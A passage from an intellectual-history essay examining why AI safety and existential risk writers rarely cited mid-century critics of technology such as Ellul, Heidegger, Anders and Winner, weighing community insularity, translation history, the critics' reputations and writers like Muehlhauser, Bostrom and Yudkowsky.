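Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, studied how people in AI safety produce and pass on what they know. Their study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the internet research journal First Monday. CITP lists the four kinds of activity they examined: community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own values and ways of establishing facts. One of these groups is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

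Ahmed described the work in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The group began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a large charity that the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried funded until his exchange collapsed, and at who did AI safety work. They also interviewed members of the AI safety community. Most members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some were philosophers or physicists. Many had read the same few books, above all *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Members posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. Ahmed said they are "just not as interdisciplinary as I think they've been made out to be" and that they pick what suits them from philosophy.

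The finding about shared reading is the most useful for explaining the missing citations. If newcomers learn the subject from three or four books, much of the later work will omit whatever those books leave out, even if nobody dislikes Ellul. But every academic field has its standard books, and sociologists who trained on Ellul may never have read Bostrom. Ahmed and her colleagues decided not to examine neighbouring communities in any depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. They also started from one funder's grants, which would tend to turn up people who already knew each other. Ahmed isn't a neutral observer either, since she calls the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and thinks institutions "fell for this hype".

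The study attracted little interest on LessWrong. Someone posted the abstract there, and the only other commenter complained that the blocks of text were too long and the main point was hard to find. Neither of them discussed the argument. One neglected post is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if Ahmed's account is right.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford described a similar community: a parallel system with its own training programmes, funders and places to publish, in which many people also live with and date one another. Transformer is not hostile to the field. It gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

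Ford's sources give reasons for the separation on both sides. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 research agenda with Critch, told her that until quite recently most academics thought work on AI alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their wariness to being wary of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". AI safety researchers saw little point in academic publishing. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they usually gave him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained to Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

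AI risk writers who skipped peer review probably would not have cited Ellul much more often if they had gone through it. Referees can ask for missing sources, but a referee at a machine learning conference would have been no more likely than the writers to know his work.

Another of Ford's examples weakens the case that distance between disciplines explains the missing citations. Many AI safety researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what the parts of a neural network do. Specialists in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to this work "reinvent" methods the specialists already had. The two groups have similar training and work on the same models. If AI safety researchers overlook earlier work by other computer scientists, a difference in discipline isn't needed to explain why they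 overlooked a French sociologist, since they may read little that doesn't circulate within their own group.

Several readers who replied to Ford's article on Transformer praised it, while others thought it unbalanced or some years out of date. One pointed out that most people who go through MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, now publish at a main conference. That objection doesn't matter much here, since the omissions in question come from earlier years. A better objection came from a reader who asked how AI safety compares with academia and doubted that academia would do better. Neither Ford nor Ahmed offers a comparison that would answer the question.

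### Hecker on existential risk research

In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, the doctoral student Kim Caspar Hecker (2018) compared the literature on existential risk with critiques of technology by Heidegger, Anders and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. He read books, papers, blog posts and institutes' web pages. From October 2014 to October 2018 he also regularly attended talks and workshops at the research centres in Cambridge and Oxford, and meetings of a parliamentary group on future generations.

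Hecker found far more disciplines than Ahmed did. His list includes public policy, computer science, law, economics, astrophysics, philosophy of science, moral philosophy, mathematics, statistics and synthetic biology. Their findings may differ partly because they counted different people. Hecker's examples include well-known scientists who sat on advisory boards, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church, while Ahmed described the people who do the daily work.

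Neither history nor political theory had a prominent place. Hecker thought this was because existential risk researchers want to reduce particular dangers and to get governments and companies to listen, and these "largely reflective disciplines" are not well suited to those aims. On his account, the field took what it could use from other disciplines, near or far. That fits Critch and Krueger, who cited sociologists on accidents but none on technology as a whole.

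But moral philosophy is a reflective discipline too, and existential risk researchers often quote it. Hecker shows that many of them start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second destroys all the generations to come. His argument gives extinction researchers a reason to treat their subject as urgent. In Hecker's reading, Heidegger instead sees the wish to secure the survival of the species as another expression of the technological will to mastery, and thinks that acting on it makes the danger worse. A researcher could therefore have known Heidegger's work well and still found no use for it in a paper on reducing risk.

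Hecker thinks that without history, people in the field came to believe they were nearly alone. He quotes Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, as writing in 2017 that "only a small community of serious thinkers" had addressed existential risks. Bostrom had counted "three serious books and one major paper" in 2009. For a later article, he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

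These remarks may not reliably show what the two men had read. Both were arguing for more research on the subject, and saying that little had been done helped their case. Ahmed notes that 80,000 Hours, the careers service of effective altruism, ranks problems partly by how neglected they are, so a neglected problem has a stronger case for receiving money and talent. The Scopus search is also a poor test, because it would miss authors who, like Anders, wrote about the end of the world using different terms.

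Hecker grants Bostrom much of the claim. Bostrom knew that others had feared for the human race, and named the biologist Rachel Carson, the Ehrlichs and the Club of Rome, whose *The Limits to Growth* warned of environmental collapse. He meant that almost nobody had studied all the possible causes of extinction as one subject, and Hecker agrees that this was new. But Hecker thinks the feeling of being alone makes sense only by the field's own practical standards, and that the underlying questions, about what technology does to human agency and to what people value, were old. Bostrom did look for predecessors, but the ones he named had warned about particular dangers, and someone looking for warnings of that kind would pass over Ellul even if they knew who he was.

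### Philosophers of technology on existential risk

The neglect was mutual. Hecker knew of two works in international relations, from 2016 and 2017, that touched on existential risk research. He found no other discussion of it in political science and hardly any in most of the humanities and social sciences. As far as he could tell, his was the first attempt to study existential risk research from outside the field. Neither he nor, it seems, anyone else counted publications in philosophy of technology separately, so it is unknown how often philosophers of technology wrote about existential risk before 2023. In one of the few clear cases, Hanks and Hanks mentioned Bostrom in 2015 but not his book on superintelligence.

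Carl Mitcham, a leading historian of the philosophy of technology, made a fuller case in *Engineering Existential Risks* (2021), a short paper for a conference of engineering teachers. He reviewed the literature from the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) to Bostrom and then to Ord's *The Precipice*. He called Ord's book an attempt to turn philosophy into engineering, but he did not pursue that criticism. Instead, he argued that most of the dangers in the book come from engineers and that Ord hopes engineers will also remove them, yet the word "engineering" isn't in the index.

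Mitcham wanted engineers to accept a limit proposed by Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering. Davis thinks engineers should plan only two or three generations ahead, because they cannot count on anyone with the right skills being there after that to maintain what they built. He concluded that they should refuse to work on the nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had to stay safe for far longer. Mitcham suggested that such refusals might slow the growth of dangerous technical powers. He was answering Ord's complaint that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. That complaint is close to what Anders wrote in 1956 about the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine.

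Yet Mitcham doesn't mention Anders. His sixteen references include a 1986 essay on risk by Winner but nothing by Ellul, Mumford or Heidegger. The same list from an AI risk writer would have looked like ignorance, but Mitcham must have known their work, because his own *Thinking through Technology* (1994) treats all three as founders of the field. He was writing a few pages for engineers and didn't need to cite the critics.

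Mitcham's paper contains mistakes that someone who regularly met people in the AI risk community would not have made. He credits Elon Musk with founding the Future of Life Institute, but according to Hecker its founders were the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. He also seems to place the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, at Cambridge with Rees, though it is in Berkeley.

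Philosophers of technology such as Anders and Jonas wrote about threats to humanity's future before there was a field of existential risk. They didn't use Bostrom's term "existential risk", so an AI risk writer searching for it would not have found them. Reading recent philosophy of technology journals wouldn't have helped much either, because by then the critics had become less influential in that field too.

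### Whether distance explains the omission

Saying that AI risk writers didn't cite the critics because the two groups were separate is nearly circular, since not citing each other is part of what makes groups separate. Separation can explain the missing citations only if it means something that could exist without them and would tend to cause them.

One possible reason AI risk writers rarely cited the mid-century critics is that they had nobody to ask about them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of expert interviews, found that limited access to people and knowledge separated AI safety from AI ethics more than disagreement about what matters did. One interviewee said it was hard to connect specialists in human-centred AI with the people who wanted to learn from them. Readers usually learn from another person that a work of French sociology from 1954 is relevant to their problem.

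Such people existed, at least by the later years. Allan Dafoe published on technological determinism in 2015, and by 2018, as Hecker records, he was running the AI governance programme at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Bostrom himself had published a chapter in a philosophy of technology collection in 2009. These are only two contacts, and neither proves that anyone discussed Ellul, but they make it hard to believe that no word of the critics could have reached the people who mattered most.

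Distance between academic fields can't explain the lack of citations either, because existential risk researchers used astrophysics and synthetic biology, which are both far from computer science. Some AI risk writers did have a low opinion of academic philosophy, which could have kept them from reading Heidegger. But then their contempt would have caused the distance.

The habits that Ahmed and Ford describe are better candidates for an explanation, because people can observe them without looking at reference lists. A student who came to the subject in 2016 through *Superintelligence* and LessWrong would have had little chance to hear of Ellul, and would have recommended the same reading to the next student. But Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in 2002, three years before he founded his institute and seven before LessWrong existed. If he left the critics out of that paper, a closed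 community can't have been the reason, because the community formed later, partly around his writing.

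## How the critics' books were published, translated and received

When Bostrom wrote "Existential Risks" in 2002, he could have read every critic's main book in English except Anders's. This weakens the explanation that the books were hard to get. It is harder to rule out that their reputation was too poor for anyone to recommend them, because the critics had lost standing among the scholars an AI risk writer might have asked.

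### Dates and translations

| Work | First published | First English edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul, *The Technological Society* | 1954, in French | 1964 |
| Heidegger, "The Question Concerning Technology" | 1954, in German | 1977 |
| Anders, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, volume I | 1956, in German | 2025 |
| Anders, volume II | 1980, in German | none from a publisher; unofficial translation online in 2015 |
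| Marcuse, *One-Dimensional Man* | 1964, in English | 1964 |
| Mumford, *The Myth of the Machine*, two volumes | 1967 and 1970, in English | 1967 and 1970 |
| Winner, *Autonomous Technology* | 1977, in English | 1977 |

Ellul's book could easily have gone untranslated. French reviewers all but ignored it in 1954, and John Wilkinson, who later translated it, could find only one review anywhere, in the London *Times*. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay published in The New Atlantis for the book's anniversary in 2014, describes how the translation came about. Wilkinson heard of the book from the novelist Aldous Huxley, then his colleague at the University of California, who thought it would rank among the century's best works of social criticism. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a think tank in Santa Barbara, arranged the translation. Kirkus Reviews, an American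 review magazine, judged that the ten-year delay had not weakened the book.

It was still in print in 2014. Ellul's other books were harder to get. *Politics without Illusion, Revolution without Violence*, the International Jacques Ellul Society's 2016 conference programme, reports that most of his sixty volumes were back in print in French and English "after a slow-down during the 1990s". A reader in 2002 might therefore have had trouble buying his later work, though not his most important book.

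The other critics' works were even easier to find. Heidegger's lecture is in *Basic Writings*, a paperback selection that philosophy students have used since 1977. Beacon Press brought out a second edition of *One-Dimensional Man* in 1991. Mumford wrote in English, and any university library would have had his books. The MIT Press, which also publishes many books on computing, released Winner's book in paperback in 1978.

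Anders is the exception. In *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, the psychologist Ernst Schraube wrote that anyone who studies what technology does to people will sooner or later come across Anders, "at least in German-speaking countries", but that most of Anders's writings were not available in English. Fuchs wrote in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* that this was still true of the main work in 2017, although volunteers had put parts of it online by then. A page at UC Santa Barbara announced in September 2014 that the long essay on radio and television from the first volume was available. Four months later, an anonymous user of the anarchist website libcom posted the whole second volume, Anders (2015), *The obsolescence of man*.

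The first published English translation of volume I of Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human* came out on 23 December 2025, according to The Portobello Bookshop's listing (2025). Anders published a second volume in 1980 and planned a third that never appeared (Dawsey, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, 2026). His letters to Claude Eatherly, who flew the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber, had been available in English since 1961, but the argument behind them was in the untranslated book.

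Anders's case is a fairly good test of whether lack of access caused the missing citations. If it had, AI risk writers should have left out Anders and cited at least some of the other critics. The three texts with search results cite none of them, including Winner, whose book was written in English. Lack of access can explain the omission of Anders but of hardly anyone else. It makes his absence from Beard and Torres's history less surprising, since his main book appeared in English only the year after their history was published.

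### The Santa Barbara conference

In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* invited some two dozen experts to Santa Barbara for a week to discuss "the nature of technology and its significance for human affairs". Technologists encountered Ellul's argument there two years before his book came out in English, so their reactions are some evidence of how AI researchers might have responded to it later.

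Ellul stayed in France and sent a paper, "The Technological Order", which Wilkinson translated. *Technology and Culture* printed the proceedings that autumn, and the contents list is on Netlib, an online archive. Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish pioneer of radar, had the opening paper. Several historians contributed, including Lynn White on medieval invention, Rupert Hall on technical change and Melvin Kranzberg, the journal's founder. Other contributors included Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, and two Jesuits, the philosopher Norris Clarke and Walter Ong, a professor of English. A. Zvorikine, a Soviet historian, wrote on the laws of technology's development, and Arthur Goldschmidt on technology in poorer countries. Huxley wrote one of the last commentaries. Being on the list doesn't prove that someone attended, since Ellul is on it, but the International Jacques Ellul Society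 confirms that Huxley was there. He went on to Berkeley to give a lecture called "The Ultimate Revolution".

The organisers expected technology to be manageable. Carl Stover, who edited the papers, wrote in his introduction that to avoid its disasters and take its opportunities "we must put it in the control of reason". Ellul denied that anyone still could, in a paper that was the longest in the issue at twenty-eight pages. He accepted that people govern particular technologies when they operate machines, build roads and print newspapers. But he argued that in doing so they adapt to what the machines and roads require, and that the whole complex of efficient methods has grown beyond anyone's control. As it grows, it also wears away the freedom and responsibility that people would need to correct it.

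Ellul's book gives automation as an example. He thought industry and the armed forces adopted it because it had become possible, and only afterwards found the economic or political reasons that seem to explain the choice.

Watson-Watt answered with a joke that did not address the argument. He suggested that Ellul was gloomy because he had grown up "mainly on a diet of printed paper", while optimists like himself had been "nurtured on wood shavings, iron and brass filings" and worse. Ellul could be just as rude, which was unlikely to win over many engineers. In the last chapter of his book, he wrote that the scientists then describing the wonders of the year 2000 had enormous power and a critical ability that "must be estimated as null". He said they had forgotten to ask how society would have to change to accommodate their inventions, and he thought only a dictatorship could make those changes.

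Piel raised little objection, except that he found Ellul's notion of technique too broad. Ong agreed with much of the paper but thought Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Scott Buchanan, a consultant to the Center, was warmer. He said that if Plato had lived among so many technical operations, he would have arrived at something like Ellul's account.

The contributors at Santa Barbara heard Ellul's argument, found it overstated and went on discussing technology. They seem to have thought he deserved an answer, which is weak evidence against the idea that technologists could not bear to listen to someone like him. But the hosts had chosen the guests, and a group that included Huxley and two Jesuits was friendlier to him than a meeting of engineers would have been. None of the contributors was known for work on computers, and they didn't take the discussion to the people who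 were starting artificial intelligence.

The Center held a Symposium on the Technological Society in 1965, and *Technology and human values* (Wilkinson, 1966) contains papers from it. But Mitcham, cited in The New Atlantis, credits other people with the American success of Ellul's book. Christian sociologists used it to criticize racism and consumerism, and political activists used it during the Vietnam War to attack the belief that America was exceptional. Neither group had much to do with mathematics or computer science, so in 1970 a student at a church college was more likely to hear about Ellul than a student of artificial intelligence at Stanford was.

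Winner did reach senior technologists. He contributed to *Modern Technology*, an issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus* (Baker, Brooks and colleagues, 1980), alongside William Baker, who had run Bell Laboratories, and Alvin Weinberg, who had directed the nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge. As late as 1980, then, the theory of autonomous technology was respectable enough to appear beside the views of people who had spent their careers building large technical systems.

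### Determinism and the empirical turn

Piel's objection persisted after the conference. According to The New Atlantis, an early reviewer thought Ellul had defined technique so broadly that he was bound to find it in every social development. A sociology professor complained that nobody could disprove the thesis because it was largely true by definition. In 1964, a reviewer in the *New York Review of Books* accused Ellul of offering "no factual information", and he wrote in to reply. His method left him open to the charge because he treated figures as background that readers could look up elsewhere. A reviewer in the libertarian magazine *Reason* thought a personal philosophy dominated what was supposed to be sociology, although Ellul had written in his foreword that he had "not set out to prove anything".

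Ellul blamed part of this on how people read him. He wrote his sociology and theology as opposed pairs, with freedom and hope discussed in the theology, and in 1981 he complained that nobody read them together. But *The Technological Society* never mentions its theological counterpart, so an engineer who read it had little reason to look for one.

From the 1980s the critics faced more organised opposition from science and technology studies, a young field that defined itself partly against technological determinism. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of the bicycle that became a model for later studies in the field. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a little frightening. Most other people thought it dangerous, and the low bicycle with two equal wheels became standard only after years of rival designs. Pinch and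 Bijker concluded that which bicycle counted as best depended on who was judging. Ellul's idea that measurement settles the choice of method looks naive in light of such cases.

Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, faults some scholarly uses of determinism for giving one cause for changes that had many, and for treating technology as an outside force that changed society without asking how society had shaped the technology. By the time AI risk writing began, many scholars in the field used "determinist" to mean mistaken, and they treated a book with that label as already refuted. Dafoe went against a settled opinion when he defended a version of determinism in 2015.

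Neither fault disposes of Ellul, though the charge of a single cause comes closer. He called technique "the prime mover of all the rest", which is hard to read as one influence among several. But his history of technique does not treat it as something from outside. He traced its rise in the nineteenth century to five conditions that came together in Europe:

- a stock of scientific knowledge that had built up over centuries
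- a growing population
- an economy both stable and adaptable
- a general intention to exploit technical possibilities
- what he called social plasticity, meaning that people had become willing to give up old taboos and the authority of traditional groups.

Technique began to produce the conditions it needed only after that. Factories drew people out of families and villages, which left them freer to move to the next factory. Ellul and his opponents therefore agreed that society had shaped technology at the start, but disagreed about whether it could still do so once the system was in place. A study of how the bicycle got its shape doesn't settle that disagreement.

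Winner had anticipated the dispute in 1977. Hess reports that Winner accepted both methodological objections but warned against "throwing out the baby with the methodological bath water", since changes in technology have large effects that somebody ought to study. Winner's better reply is that technology is a kind of legislation. A small group may argue freely over the design of a road network or a power grid, but once it is built it sets terms for millions of people who had no part in the argument, so the designers' freedom to choose is not evidence that anybody else has it. Hess, who works in science and technology studies, takes Winner's side on most of this. So the field was never unanimous about these critics, and it judged Ellul more harshly than Winner.

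Philosophers of technology made a similar change in the 1990s, which Dutch philosophers called the empirical turn. They thought Heidegger and Ellul had asked what makes modern technology as a whole possible and judged it without looking closely at any particular device. Peter-Paul Verbeek's work on ultrasound in pregnancy is an example of the closer study they wanted. The scan makes the foetus visible as a separate patient, and expectant parents then have to decide what to do about a bad result. Nobody could have learned about these effects from a general theory of technology, and it would be odd to call them either domination or progress.

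The philosopher Albert Borgmann had already complained in 1984 that Ellul used technology "to explain everything" and left technology itself unexplained. Evgeny Morozov brought the complaint to general readers in 2013, when he asked them to give up "this talk of 'Technology' with a big T". Winner fared better in the turn. Hans Achterhuis, who edited a well-known book on it, included him among the six American philosophers who were doing the new work properly.

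A defender of Ellul can answer that his subject was the combined effect of many reasonable choices. Ellul granted that people govern particular technologies, so a hundred good studies of devices under control would not refute his claim about the whole. Similarly, someone who studied each of Critch's automated companies separately would find sensible managers in every one. The answer is sound within limits, but it strengthens the sociology professor's complaint. If successful control over particular technologies can't count against the thesis, Ellul should have explained what would.

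Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, and in 1934 Ellul decided that a man with such poor political judgment could not help anyone understand the world. Ellul had not read Heidegger, so *The Technological Society* would not have led its readers to him. Ellul's own most notorious admirer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs and whose manifesto draws on that book. Bill Joy's 2000 article, which Critch and Krueger cite, quotes a long passage from the manifesto about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they can no longer refuse the machines' decisions. So a version of the critics' argument did reach AI risk writers, but under Kaczynski's name. That might have put them off Ellul, but only if they knew Kaczynski had read him.

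### Asking a specialist in 2005

Suppose a newcomer to AI risk in 2005 had asked for earlier writing on technology out of control. A sociologist of technology would probably have called Ellul a determinist and recommended the bicycle study. A philosopher of technology might have called him a classic and suggested starting with something more recent. Both would have mentioned Ellul, whom Mitcham counted among the founders of the field, so the newcomer would have learned the critics' names but also been warned about them.

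People who have been warned off a book tend to dismiss it in a footnote or explain that their own claim is not the discredited one. An AI risk writer who had heard the case against technological determinism had good reason to do this when arguing that competition would force everyone to adopt AI, because any sociologist would raise the objection at once. Critch and Russell defended the idea that an industry could threaten the world but said nothing about determinism, so it seems more likely that they had never been warned off the critics' books.

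The critics' poor standing among specialists therefore can't explain much about why AI risk writers rarely cited them unless those writers talked to specialists, and there is little sign that many did. If it were the reason, they would also have cited whoever had replaced the critics, but Critch and Russell named neither the critics nor their successors.

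## What AI risk writers said about philosophy and progress

Some AI risk writers published their views on which philosophers were worth reading and on people who feared technology. These remarks are the most direct test of the idea that the mid-century critics went uncited because of their anti-modern tone. A popular writer who calls old philosophy useless can shape what hundreds of newcomers read, so the remarks are good evidence of a community's reading habits. They are much weaker evidence of why a particular author didn't cite Ellul in a particular paper. Luke Muehlhauser, Bostrom and Yudkowsky made some of the frankest remarks, and didn't mention Ellul in them.

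### Muehlhauser's reading advice

Muehlhauser wrote a series of posts on philosophy for LessWrong in 2011 and 2012. He was more influential than most people who posted there. By the end of 2012 he was running Yudkowsky's research institute, and he later led AI governance grants at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

In a 2011 post, Luke Muehlhauser called philosophy a diseased discipline. He was hardest on continental philosophy, the mainly French and German tradition that includes Heidegger and Marcuse, much of which he thought didn't try to be clear or to respect science. He rated the analytic philosophy of English-speaking universities a little higher. He also thought philosophers spent far too long on dead authors. He advised anyone with a philosophical problem to study mathematics and science, then ask a fellow rationalist who knew philosophy which works were useful. Readers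 who followed this advice would have learned of Ellul only if the person they asked knew of him.

*Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant* (Muehlhauser, 2012) set out what philosophy students should read. Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who worked out how to reason about causes with probabilities, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who studied errors of judgment. Muehlhauser proposed twelve exchanges, such as more game theory and less moral philosophy based on intuition. In six of them, he wanted less "pre-1980" work, such as pre-1980 philosophy of mind. He recommended eight books, all in editions from 2005 or later.

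The mid-century critics wrote almost all their work on technology before 1980. In the comments, a university philosopher asked why Muehlhauser had chosen that date, and listed older authors who were still worth reading, including Bertrand Russell, Turing and Good. Muehlhauser answered that he had asked for less of the old work, not none, and that there were a few shining exceptions. He did not explain why he chose 1980. His exceptions were formal and scientific, so a reader could follow his advice and still admire Good's 1965 paper while ignoring Winner's 1977 book.

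The same philosopher said his own training had included more Kahneman than Plato. Other readers objected too. A philosophy graduate recommended studying Hegel for three months as mental exercise, and someone else thought Muehlhauser barely knew the field he wanted to reform. But a student of physics and computer science wished he had seen the post two years earlier, before wasting credits on two philosophy classes. Muehlhauser wanted readers like him. He explained in the comments that he couldn't change universities fast enough, so he hoped to help self-taught people and computer science students who might work on AI safety avoid being "mind-poisoned by a standard philosophical education". He was also spending hundreds of hours talking with promising people.

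Muehlhauser objected to vagueness and ignorance of science, not to gloom, and he would presumably have been just as impatient with an optimistic continental philosopher. Philosophy of technology doesn't appear on either side of his twelve exchanges. His posts are therefore better evidence of a preference for formal methods than of a dislike of the critics' tone.

In the 2011 post, he advised writers always to cite the relevant literature, and warned that anyone who found little of it had probably not looked hard enough. But he also described approvingly how Yudkowsky had worked out most of his philosophy alone and only later checked which standard position it resembled. A professional philosopher who joined the discussion under that post had said elsewhere on the site that working in isolation usually leads to mistakes and reinventions, but also to new ideas. Someone who works this way will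 leave out many predecessors, whatever tone they write in.

### Bostrom and his opponents

The critics' tone should have mattered most to people with high hopes for technology, and several early AI risk writers had very high hopes. They were transhumanists, who want to use technology to make people live much longer, think better and perhaps become something more than human. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and "Existential Risks" appeared in the movement's journal. Yudkowsky shared many of these hopes. A mocking article in the New Statesman (2025) describes his view that a digital copy of your brain would be you, so you could live forever in it.

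Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the movement from the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh to the mailing lists of the 1990s. Towards the end he discussed its opponents, the "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to change human nature. The sources he listed for their ideas included the Greek notion of hubris, the Luddites, Marx, and Continental philosophers' "critiques of technology, technocracy, and the rationalistic mindset". The last phrase accurately describes the work of Ellul, Heidegger and Marcuse.

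So Bostrom knew by 2005 that this kind of writing existed, and he had placed it on the opposing side. If *Superintelligence* leaves the critics out, it isn't because he had never heard of the genre, though he may have known very little about it. His 2005 essay gives no reference for the Continental critiques, although it gives one for almost everyone else it discusses. It mentions Heidegger only as the teacher of Hans Jonas, and José Ortega y Gasset, a Spanish philosopher who wrote about technology, only as someone who recommended yoga as a remedy. The reference list includes Turing, Good and Bill Joy but not Ellul, Mumford, Marcuse or Winner. The essay came three years after "Existential Risks", so it can't show what Bostrom knew when he wrote that paper.

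*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) responds directly to one of these philosophers, Jonas. It quotes his worry that people who redesign their children gain power over defenceless later generations, which he called "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replied that our descendants would have better technology than we do, so they could undo any change they disliked. That is a good reply about genes, but it would not work for a superintelligence like the one in his 2014 book, which could keep control against everybody's wishes, including those of people not yet born. Jonas had identified a problem that later became central to Bostrom's own work, but Bostrom engaged with him as an opponent in a debate about designing babies.

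The same essay gives some idea of how Bostrom might have reacted to Ellul. Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's council on bioethics, had written that mastery over human nature would inevitably turn people into contented cows. Bostrom called this "exceedingly pessimistic", and said that the forecast was unsupported and that Kass was wrong to call the outcome inevitable. He also complained that people sometimes invoke human dignity as a substitute for clear ideas.

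Still, Bostrom quoted Kass at length, along with Jonas, Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas. If he had chosen his citations to avoid gloomy authors, he should have left out these four as well. In his history of transhumanism, he suggested that transhumanists should perhaps be more sensitive to the worry that technology erodes subtle human values. He cited opponents when he had a dispute with them, and Kass advised a president who could restrict research.

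A passage in Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* may explain more than the one about opponents. Bostrom listed kinds of work that help narrow down what humanity's future could be like: physical and chemical simulation, economic analysis, evolution theory, probability theory, game theory and cosmology. He said any serious attempt to think about technology's long-term effects should take their results into account. He did not name history, sociology or political theory. A researcher who took this list as a guide would have had no particular reason to look for Ellul or Winner, even if the researcher had nothing against them.

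### Yudkowsky's allergy

The best evidence for the tone explanation is Yudkowsky's (2008) *Raised in Technophilia*, a memoir of how he came to see technology as dangerous. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered the Ehrlichs' and the Club of Rome's predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up thinking of history as a long fight between scientists and engineers, who had made people rich enough for democracy, and opponents of vaccination and steam engines, including "theologians calling for a return to a perfect age that never existed". Ellul was a lay theologian, so a hasty reader could easily have counted him among those opponents.

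Yudkowsky also scorned people who took a middle position and said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He thought they wanted either easy applause or an excuse to regulate. He wrote that he came to the subject "allergized" against anyone who sounded like that.

By his account, in 1997 or 1998 he noticed other enthusiasts saying foolish things about nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. They thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. He thought attack would be easier, and realised for the first time that the human race might not survive. But because of the allergy, any departure from enthusiasm "felt like joining the pretenders to Deep Wisdom", and he kept most of his old plans. He still wanted to build AI as fast as possible, now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He recognised this as a mistake only later.

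By Yudkowsky's own account, his dislike of a group of people made him slower to follow an argument about human extinction. A feeling that strong could also have kept him from reading Ellul's *The Technological Society*, but he doesn't say that it did. The people he names as being on the wrong side are environmentalists such as Paul Ehrlich and Jeremy Rifkin, and he may never have thought about Ellul.

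Yudkowsky still thought in 2008 that the allergy was partly justified. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful medicines out, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. A reader objected that the estimate ignores the useless medicines that quacks never try to sell because they know the regulator would stop them. Another reader, Brian Jaress, found the framework strange. He had never thought of technology as a single thing to judge good or bad until he had heard about many particular cases. Philosophers of the empirical turn made much the same complaint about Ellul. He and the young Yudkowsky had both treated technology as one thing, though they disagreed about whether it was good.

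### What such readers would have found in Ellul

Ellul wrote that "man is caught like a fly in a bottle", and that our attempts at culture and freedom have become mere entries in technique's filing cabinet. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, *The Technological Society* also claims that jazz enslaves its listeners, that Montessori schools, which let small children choose their own activities, are a covert way of fitting them to society, and that professional sport is technical skill for people whom industrial work has already made mechanical. The essay says such claims are "rotten sociology" if taken literally.

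The essay also gives a kinder reading, which Ellul's translator seems to have shared, that Ellul exaggerated deliberately to show where society would end up if nothing changed. But a reader has to trust an author to read him that way. LessWrong encouraged people to say exactly what they believed and how confident they were, so its members were unlikely to give Ellul the benefit of the doubt. Ellul also wrote that his inquiry had escaped from "formal logic", which he thought gave no account of reality. A student who had taken Muehlhauser's advice might well have stopped reading there. Anyone who went on to Ellul's later work would have found him saying that the only way out of technique was Christian faith.

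The libertarian review of Ellul in *Reason* shows how strongly people who admired technology could dislike such a book. The reviewer called technique a "devil-word" and Ellul's "own personal demon", a force that Ellul had personified. He was angry that Ellul thought the differences between America and the Soviet Union superficial. He imagined Ellul's followers smashing machines, or quietly giving them up, until the world sank into "a new Dark Age". Merton had written in his introduction that the book was not a Luddite tract, but the reviewer evidently disagreed. The early Californian transhumanists might have sympathised with the reviewer, since their movement had, in Bostrom's words, "a clear libertarian flavor".

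Ellul's gloom also bothered people who knew the subject. Plough, a Christian magazine, reports that most philosophers of technology today give him a footnote and dismiss him within a sentence or two. It says that even those who hardly understand him recognise "his foreboding" and know why they want to ignore him. Another essay in The New Atlantis, by an author who keeps returning to Ellul, grants that he sounds antiquated to an optimist and complains about his abstract style. If Plough is right, philosophers put off by his tone still cite him, even though they don't give him a fair hearing. AI risk writers who had read him and been put off might have been expected to leave a few dismissive footnotes too.

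### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think the trouble lies deeper than tone. They argue that most research on existential risk has followed what they call the techno-utopian approach, which rests on three beliefs:

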